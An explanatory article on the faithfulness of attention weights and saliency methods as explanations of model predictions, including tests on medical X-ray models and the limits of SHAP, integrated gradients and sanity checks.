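Developers often show attention weights as an explanation because the model has already computed them and they are easy to draw. How much the weights reveal depends on the model. They agree fairly well with other measures of input importance in some simple text classifiers, but mostly do not in the medical vision-language models that researchers have tested. The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's answers began in 2019, and concerned models that were smaller than today's and used attention differently.

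### The case against attention

Many language models at the time were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The usual classifier read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention step gave each vector a weight, and the classifier computed its answer from the weighted average. There was only one set of weights to show, with no layers or heads to choose between.

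Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the answer. They tested both predictions on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text.

For the first test they used gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each word's input, and leave-one-out, an occlusion test that deletes one word at a time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the lists agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means that they agree on 55%. Random rankings would agree on 50% on average.

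| Task | Recurrent model, attention and gradients | Recurrent model, attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
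| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The ranges cover the two possible answers. The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention step, so a word's vector contains no information from its neighbours. Its attention weights agreed with the gradients much better than the recurrent model's did on every task, and in text classification τ was at least 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent model's weights did worse because they belong to vectors that may contain information from the whole text, while the heatmap assigns them to single words.

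Noise could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. A long document has many irrelevant words, and their more or less arbitrary ranking lowers τ. This should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on all but one task those two measures agreed with each other better than leave-one-out agreed with attention.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and replaced its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text, and often found little change in the output even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste". They found weights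 that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's score for the review being positive stayed at 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that barely overlapped with the originals.

The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as true measures of a word's importance, and they admitted that no value of τ marks the point where attention becomes a reliable explanation. They also acknowledged that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words even if it disagrees on the rest. They granted that the model might be very unlikely to produce the substitute weights by itself, and that a text can contain several good reasons for the same answer.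 They drew firm conclusions only about recurrent models.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights. A model learns the parts that compute its attention weights together with its other parts, so substituting other weights creates a combination that the trained model would not have produced. The search for substitute weights also had too much freedom. The average film review has 179 words, and a classifier with two possible answers combines all 179 vectors into one number, which many different sets of weights can produce. Finding another set with the same result shows that a different explanation was possible, but not that the model's own weights are a false explanation.

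Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the same model with equal weights on all words. If it does just as well, the task doesn't require learned attention, and the attention weights can't explain much. On the baseball and hockey messages, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and on news articles from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations in text classification came from the baseball and hockey task, so their most striking figure comes from a model that barely needed attention. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, which suggests that attention mattered there.

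They next trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights stayed much the same for short sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that a deliberate search could find very different weights for those patients. This doesn't make any one model's weights unfaithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

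The third test used a diagnostic network, a small model that looks at each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. If the recurrent model's attention weights were arbitrary, they would not help the diagnostic network. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights in the diagnostic network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
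|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights helped the small network on all four tasks, more than weights the small network learned for itself. They evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show which words drove the recurrent model's answer, because a word can be a good clue to a patient's diabetes whether or not a particular model used it.

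The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than Jain and Wallace's search for substitute weights one text at a time, but it often worked. On full film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, about the same as the original, with very different weights. On diabetes, the score fell to 0.690 when the weights were about as different. As guides for the diagnostic network, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The exception was anaemia, where they did as well as the original weights.

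Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor results as evidence that ordinary training gives attention weights a meaning that is hard to fake. But the film review adversary classified reviews as accurately as the original model, even though its weights were worse at showing which words carried the opinion. Someone who saw only its accuracy and heatmaps could not tell that the heatmaps were worse than the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such models exist and that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model, but they held that attention could still provide a plausible explanation, and sometimes more than that.

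By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that attention in recurrent models agrees poorly with other measures of importance and that very different weights can lead to the same predictions. But Jain and Wallace expected an explanation to rule out very different alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it was enough for the weights to give one explanation among several.

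### Why changing the weights made so little difference

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a likely cause in the vectors that the weights multiply. In an ordinary recurrent model, information about the answer spreads to the vectors at nearly every position. When they put all of the model's attention on a single word in a news article, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of 0.887, averaged over all words. If almost any word's vector leads to the same answer, changing the weights hardly affects it.

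A little algebra makes this clearer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tests which of a language model's reasoning steps affect later ones, removes a step by setting its attention weights to zero and scaling up the others so that they again sum to 1. If a part has weight w and value v, and the output before its removal is o, then

fall in output = (w / (1 − w)) × (v − o)

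The effect of removing a part of the input depends on its attention weight and on how far its value is from the output, which is the weighted average of all the values. If every value is the same, removing a part changes nothing, even if it had 90% of the weight.

Tutek and Šnajder therefore trained models with a penalty that keeps each word's vector close to the word itself. On full film reviews, this lowered the F1 score only from 88.3 to 87.1 on a scale of 100. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered the score by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary model. The answer now depended much more on the weights, which is necessary but not sufficient for an attention map to be a good explanation. Tutek and Šnajder did not consider their method foolproof, and most of their datasets had no human markings of the relevant words to check against.

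They also tried stacking several recurrent layers. For ordinary models on film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that attention weights are less informative about the answer when the vectors have already passed through several layers, as they have in most of a transformer.

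### What changes in a transformer

A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and it isn't obvious which heads' weights to show. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed heads one at a time. Most of the 144 heads in BERT made little difference to its performance, and the heads with the largest weights were not necessarily the important ones. An average over all heads therefore includes many that hardly affect the answer.

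The weights also leave out the values, which are the vectors they multiply. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a word's rarity and its attention weight, but a strong one (0.75) between its rarity and the length of its vector. BERT gives common words such as "the" less influence by shortening their vectors, and a map of the weights does not show this. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words with their translations more accurately when they took the lengths into account.

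Information also moves between positions as it passes through the layers. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that the text of a prompt changes the vectors at an object's position in the image. When the researchers froze those vectors from a late layer onwards, so that the text could no longer change them, the model became less confident of the right answer about the object. So by the later layers, the vector at a lung patch's position may depend on the doctor's question as well as on the lung. A large attention weight there doesn't show which of the two the model used.

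Finally, attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a part of the input supported the answer or counted against it. In the three-patch example, a heatmap would be brightest over the rib patch, which has the largest weight, even though that patch lowers the output. Removing it raises the output from 0.89 to 2.46, because most of its weight passes to the lung patch, which has a much larger value. Removing the lung patch lowers the output to 0.21.

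*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the largest attention weight falls on a part of the input that counts against the model's answer. The researchers removed that part and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if the part supported the answer. The model instead became more confident in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about photographs. The models tested on photographs included two transformers, and in a separate test on text, the errors became more common as the researchers added layers. When a doctor sees a heatmap for a "pneumonia" answer, a bright area may therefore be one that made the model less confident in pneumonia.

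### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is the best-known attempt to deal with the many layers. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in 2020 as a way to follow attention from the final layer back to the input. It starts by averaging the heads in each layer, which gives one table of weights, A, per layer. Each row of the table shows how one position distributes its attention over all the positions. Since a transformer adds the result of attention to what a position already contained, rollout assumes that half of the new vector comes from attention and half from the position itself:

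Ã = (A + I) / 2

Here I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

rollout = Ã(L) × … × Ã(2) × Ã(1)

The row for the classification token shows how much of its final content the method traces back to each patch.

Suppose a two-layer model has a classification token, a lung patch and a border patch. In the first layer, the border position attends only to the lung, and the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the token gives a weight of 0.8 to the border position and 0.2 to the lung position, so a map of that layer would be much brighter at the border. Rollout combines both layers and assumes that, in each one, a position keeps half its content and takes the other half through attention. After the first layer, half of the border position's content comes from the lung. In the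 second layer, the token takes 0.4 from the border position and 0.1 from the lung position. The lung patch therefore gets 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the border patch gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the lung is brighter on the rollout map.

Rollout corrects for some of the mixing, but it leaves out the values, the small network that follows attention in each layer, and whether a patch supported the answer. It also counts every head equally and assumes the same half-and-half split everywhere. Only a test can show whether the corrected map is any more faithful.

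### A test on medical models

Sadanandan and Behzadan provide the most direct evidence on X-rays. They asked models whether a particular finding was present in a chest X-ray. They mainly tested three versions of MedGemma, one as released and two with further training, but also included LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one.

They first checked whether attention was concentrated where radiologists had marked the finding. On 637 X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, they took the tenth of each image with the most attention and scored its overlap with the radiologist's box. For the basic MedGemma, the score was 0.037 for the radiologist's box and between 0.042 and 0.052 for boxes shifted or placed at random. Attention overlapped the radiologist's box no more than it overlapped boxes in the wrong place. This held across nine groups of layers and all three versions of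 the model.

They then compared attention with the effect of greying out each patch. The table's last two columns show how much of each map fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Rank correlation between attention and occlusion | Occlusion effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, as released | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers trained further | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
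| MedGemma, all layers trained further | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

For MedGemma, the marked area mattered more to the answer than the heatmap suggested, so a radiologist who judged the model by its heatmaps would have underrated it. Qwen3-VL's heatmaps would have been falsely reassuring. A fifth of its attention fell inside the box, the highest share in the table, but hiding that area had little effect compared with hiding the rest of the image.

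The only positive correlation, LLaVA-RAD's, also gives little reason to trust attention as an explanation. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for its attention to match. A rank correlation doesn't measure how small the effects were.

All of these correlations are weak. When Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, attention and occlusion disagreed more clearly, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26 for the three versions of MedGemma. But on 300 X-rays from another collection, VinDr-CXR, the ordinary correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The evidence suggests that attention was a very poor guide to which patches mattered, and it does not support a rule that people should look wherever the heatmap is dark.

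Attention rollout did not help. On 643 X-rays from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined the findings, the brightest point of the rollout map fell inside the outline in 0.3% of cases. On PadChest, rollout's correlations with the size of the occlusion effects ranged from −0.18 to −0.26, similar to those of the raw weights.

A poor result can also mean that the test is bad, so Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two ordinary X-ray classifiers as controls, using Grad-CAM heatmaps. Both matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than chance on every measure, which shows that scoring against the outlines can detect a heatmap in roughly the right place. The contrast with the vision-language models is weaker than this suggests, because one classifier had 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, while the best vision-language model had 21.4% of its attention there. Sadanandan and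 Behzadan also report no correlation with occlusion for the classifiers, so the controls do not show what a good score on that test would look like.

The study covers fairly small models and yes-or-no questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan claim only that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable way to tell whether a model used the right evidence, not that all explanations of such models fail.

### Looking in the right place

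Harrison.ai's results for its own radiology model seem to suggest the opposite. The model drafts reports and answers questions about X-rays. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the region the model attended to fell within the area marked as relevant in a reference dataset.

| Test | Attended region was correct | Answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
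| Fractures (FracAtlas) | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Chest findings (MS-CXR) | 90.2% | 61.2% |

Mall and colleagues accept that attention weights alone are not faithful explanations. They still take the chest result as evidence that the model's answers are grounded in the image, because the model's attention was on the right area even when its answer was wrong.

These hit rates are much better than anything in the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan. The difference may be real, since Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a specialised model trained on about 6.5 million studies. The fracture result is more impressive than the chest result, because most fractures take up little of an X-ray and a random region would usually miss them. A chest finding such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung can cover a large area, so a map that was always bright in the middle of the chest would often score a hit. Mall and colleagues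 give no figure for random or shifted regions, so it is hard to know how far the 90.2% exceeds chance.

Even a hit rate far above chance would not establish that the region caused the answer. When asked about an enlarged heart, a model could attend to the heart because the question mentions it, but answer "yes" because that is the usual answer to such questions in its training data. Its heatmap would still count as a perfect hit. This is a realistic worry because LLaVA-RAD shows that a medical model can answer almost entirely without the image.

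The table's two columns also show that the region and the answer are only loosely connected. The region was correct in 90.2% of the chest cases and the answer in only 61.2%, so at least 29% of them combined a correct region with a wrong answer. In at least 11.5% of the fracture cases, the model answered correctly while its attended region missed the fracture. Another part of the image, the wording of the question or luck must have contributed to many of those correct answers.

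Researchers have to change a region to find out whether it mattered. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model whose attention to the image they could not extract. They hid the area a radiologist had marked, hid a random area of the same size, and compared the effects on the model's preference for its answer. Hiding the marked area had a much larger effect on VinDr-CXR images, by 0.568. On PadChest images the difference was only 0.038, which could easily have been chance. The researchers could therefore establish, without a heatmap, that the model relied on the marked area in VinDr-CXR but apparently not in PadChest.

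### Changing attention directly

In several experiments from 2026, researchers changed the attention weights inside a transformer rather than changing the input by hiding part of an image. Jain and Wallace had done much the same with recurrent networks.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) describes a test in which researchers kept a vision-language model's total attention to the image fixed while it answered, and changed only how that attention was spread over the image. One condition used a pattern the model had produced earlier in its reasoning, and another used an equally concentrated pattern in random places. Changing the pattern changed the answers, but the model's own pattern was not reliably better than the random one at recovering correct answers. The location of the model's focus, which a heatmap is supposed to show, seems to have mattered less than how narrow the focus was. Even an ideal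 pattern recovered only 49% to 60% of the answers in question.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made four small language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which other experiments had suggested help a model keep track of a sentence. Attention to these words rose by 16% to 24%, but the models did not get better overall at using the earlier text. Two showed no significant effect, one improved over short distances and got worse over long ones, and one seemed to get worse, though only two runs support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. They confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances, so it may have been smaller over long ones. The experiment tested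 whether extra attention improved performance, not whether a model's normal weights show what it used.

Researchers can also block attention between two parts of the input. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) prevented a vision-language model from attending to the question as it answered "yes" or "no". This reduced accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came after the image, but had no effect when the question came first. In both cases the model was still using the question, because attention in earlier layers had copied its content to the punctuation and instructions that followed it. An attention map for the answer would show some of the weight on a full stop, but a reader could not tell from the map that the full stop held content from the question.

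Blocking therefore measures only the direct connection between two positions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes a similar limitation in its own method. Setting the weights of one reasoning step to zero doesn't undo the influence it has already had on later steps.

These experiments show that attention affects a transformer's answers, which Jain and Wallace's results on recurrent networks might have led someone to doubt. The experiments give much less support to the idea that the parts with the largest weights mattered most.

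### When attention weights are usable evidence

An attention map is most informative when the model has a single attention step and hasn't mixed the inputs together before it. Jain and Wallace tested an averaging model of this kind. A lender or hospital that wants to rely on attention could choose such a model or train one with a penalty like Tutek and Šnajder's. It should then check that the model does worse when its attention weights are all made equal. This check is harder in a large transformer because equalising every head at once would probably break the model, so researchers would have to test heads or layers separately.

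A transformer's attention weights need to be combined with at least the value vectors and some indication of the direction of each input's effect before they can be read as reasons. Liu and colleagues found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the share of maps with the wrong direction from 28–40% to 2–6%. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried a similar product on MedGemma, but it still correlated negatively with the size of the occlusion effects, so a correction that works on one model and task may not help on another.

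Whoever deploys the system therefore has to compare its attention maps with occlusion tests on the same model, using the kind of images and questions it will receive. The tests should also cover random regions of the same size and check that the model's answers change when the image is missing. A hospital that switches to a new version of the model has to repeat these tests, since further training changed the results for MedGemma.

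If the hospital can run occlusion tests, it could show doctors the occlusion map and leave attention out. The main argument for attention is then that it takes less computation. An attention map comes from the same run of the model that produces the answer, while an occlusion map takes hundreds of runs. A compromise is to hide only the few areas the attention map highlights, along with some random ones, and see whether the answer changes. That takes perhaps ten runs and can show that a highlighted area did not matter. But it will usually miss an important area that the attention map did not highlight, such as a hospital's marking in the corner of the film.

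## Do other ways of computing saliency do better?

Saliency methods fix some of the faults of attention weights. They can produce a separate map for each possible answer, and many show whether a part of the input counted for or against that answer. However, no method has proved the most faithful across models and tasks, and two methods often give different maps for the same answer. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

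### How the main methods work

Let f(x) be the model's score for one answer, such as "pneumonia", when the input is x. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel:

score of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

If a pixel has a gradient of 2, making the pixel very slightly brighter raises the model's score by twice that amount. Gradients are a poor guide to which pixels produced the answer, because once the score is near its maximum, slightly more or less evidence barely changes it. The pixels that raised the score can then have gradients near zero, a problem known as saturation. Gradient maps also look noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image.

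Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer contains a stack of grids, and each grid records where in the image the network detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM gives grid Aₖ a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the score over all positions in that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The map shows where the network detected patterns that raise the score for this answer. The grids are much coarser than the image, so the map is a few soft patches of colour. The last step prevents the map from showing any evidence against the answer.

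Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline x′, often a completely black image. It fades gradually from the baseline to the real image and averages the gradients along the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the model gives the X-ray 0.9 for pneumonia and the black image 0.1, the pixel scores add up to 0.8. Each score therefore measures how much a pixel contributed to the difference in output between this image and the baseline, and a poor baseline can hide evidence. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a problem when explaining a diagnosis of collapsed lung, because the air around the lung looks dark on an X-ray.

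LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used for the husky experiment, needs only the model's outputs. The simple model that it fits to the partly hidden inputs has one score for each of their d parts:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φᵢ is the part's score. The fit gives more weight to versions with fewer hidden parts, so the scores describe the additive formula that best approximates the model on inputs close to the original.

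Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how players should divide what they earn together. To apply them to a model, one hides every part of the input, reveals the parts one at a time, and notes how far the score moves when part i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(earlier parts and i) − f(earlier parts)]

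Shapley values fairly divide the credit for the change in the model's output when the input goes from hidden to visible, and the scores add up to the whole change. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computing, since 20 parts already have more than a million combinations. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or approximate these values. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of formula as LIME but weights the partly hidden versions of the input so that the scores are Shapley values.

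LIME and SHAP explanations both depend on how the developer hides a feature from the model. To hide an applicant's age from a credit model, a developer could replace it with the ages of random applicants or of applicants with similar jobs and incomes. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two choices give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which age and income are not.

### Two correct answers

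Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a score of 1 if at least one lung is cloudy, and 0 otherwise. A patient with two cloudy lungs gets a score of 1.

As before, an occlusion test gives each lung 0, because the other lung is enough to keep the score at 1. A lung's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the score over both orders of revealing the lungs. If the left lung is revealed first, the score rises from 0 to 1, so the left lung gets 1 and the right lung then adds 0. In the other order, the right lung gets 1 and the left lung gets 0, so each lung averages 0.5.

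Both results are correct. The zeros show that removing either lung alone would not have changed the answer, and the halves show that the two lungs share the credit for it equally. A radiologist who suspects that one of the cloudy areas is a fault in the film needs the zeros, because they show that the fault would not have changed the diagnosis. Someone who wants to know whether the model uses the lungs at all needs the halves.

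If the model instead answers "pneumonia" only when both lungs are cloudy, hiding either lung lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the occlusion test gives each lung an importance of 1. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each.

| Method | Score of each lung if either is enough | Score of each lung if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion test | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, from two clear lungs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
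| Shapley values, from two hidden lungs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient methods need a score for partly cloudy lungs, so the table uses a + b − ab for the first rule and ab for the second, where a and b are how cloudy each lung is, from 0 (clear) to 1 (cloudy). The LIME figures assume that each hidden lung halves a version's weight in the fit, and a different weighting would change them.

The last two methods cannot distinguish these models, although a doctor would care a great deal about the difference. The baseline also matters. Sarpong and Commey show that, for the second rule, integrated gradients gives a cue 0 if the baseline already contains it, and gives the other cue 1. The model and the patient are the same, but the patient is now being compared with someone who already had one cloudy lung. They conclude that a map means little unless its author also reports the baseline and the other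 assumptions behind it.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

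The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. On a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs matched in less than 10% of the positions in their rankings of the 11 most important words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

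On the data about defendants, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient × input, but the methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other. This fits the idea that the methods measure different things. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input, and the second measures how much each input contributes to the output. For example, in the model f = 2a + b, if a is 0.1 and b is 3, the output is more sensitive to a, but b contributes 3 and a contributes only 0.2.

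The fact that the methods answer different questions can't explain all of their disagreement. KernelSHAP and LIME both estimate contributions by hiding parts of the input, yet on text KernelSHAP agreed with the other methods noticeably less than LIME did. Krishna and colleagues also found that the methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on a simple statistical model. They suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors.

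In another study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This suggests that professionals may not be able to resolve the disagreement reliably before a doctor or judge sees the map.

### The impossibility theorem

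People often use saliency scores to predict what would happen if the input changed a little. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a marking on the film affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from SHAP or integrated gradients may answer such questions no better than random guessing.

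Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses only an applicant's credit score, and that it gives a 50% chance of approval at the baseline score of 600 and 70% at the applicant's score of 700. Completeness requires the explanation to give her credit score +0.2, whatever the model does at other scores. The explanation is therefore the same whether a few more points would help her, because the chance of approval rises steadily, or hurt her, because it peaks at 680 and then falls.

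The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

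Under these conditions, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input, because the model's behaviour further away can offset the effect on the score. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients meet the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

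The theorem covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well the scores predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They checked these predictions by running the networks on altered copies of the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

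The image result is weaker evidence against saliency methods than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. A single pixel rarely matters much, and people read heatmaps by region. The experiment doesn't show whether a bright region of several hundred pixels is equally uninformative.

Despite the theorem, all of these methods are accurate for linear models, and a gradient reliably describes the effect of a small enough change. The best option, though, is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing some pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs. For the ten pixels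 of a watermark, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows so fast with the number of pixels.

Checking every possible small change to ten pixels takes that much computation. A hospital that only wants to know what happens when it removes the watermark needs one extra run per image and no saliency map.

### Randomising the model

For several years, developers mostly judged new saliency methods by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that none of the best-known gradient methods came with a quantitative test of whether its maps were right. SmoothGrad's developers explained that they compared maps visually because nobody knew what the correct ones were. Judging by eye favoured methods that produced sharp, attractive maps.

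Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that doesn't require knowing the correct map. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so if they are replaced with random numbers, a map that explained the trained network should change. The researchers randomized the weights of Inception v3, a Google image classifier, one block of layers at a time from the output down to the input. They also ran the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

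Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values inside the network and produces crisp outlines, stayed the same even when every weight was random. A radiologist could not tell a trained network from a useless one by looking at such a map. Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a model.

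Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the originals. But the signs were scrambled, and the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the shapes in the image show through whatever the gradients are. Someone looking at an ordinary heatmap without signs could easily miss the change.

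In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images of digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Later work showed that a method can fail these tests without being faulty, so the results are weaker grounds for discarding the failed methods than some researchers thought. Yona and Greenfeld (2021, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) noted that a picture of a digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network should respond to it, and a random one probably will too, so similar maps may both be correct. They built tasks in which the correct map for the trained network was known and should differ from the random network's. In one task, each image put two photographs together, such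 as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. First, it rewards maps that change when the network is randomised, and they proved that uninformative noise gets close to the best possible score on a common measure of image similarity. This unfairly favours plain gradients, which are noisy. Second, when only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still work. If they ignore a patch of grass, the whole network ignores it too, so a faithful map should leave the patch dark both before and after randomisation. In a test that replaced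 regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation was clearly more faithful than gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of its ranking under randomisation.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

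The other version makes every weight random at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, using entropy, a standard measure of disorder:

result = (entropy afterwards − entropy before) / entropy before

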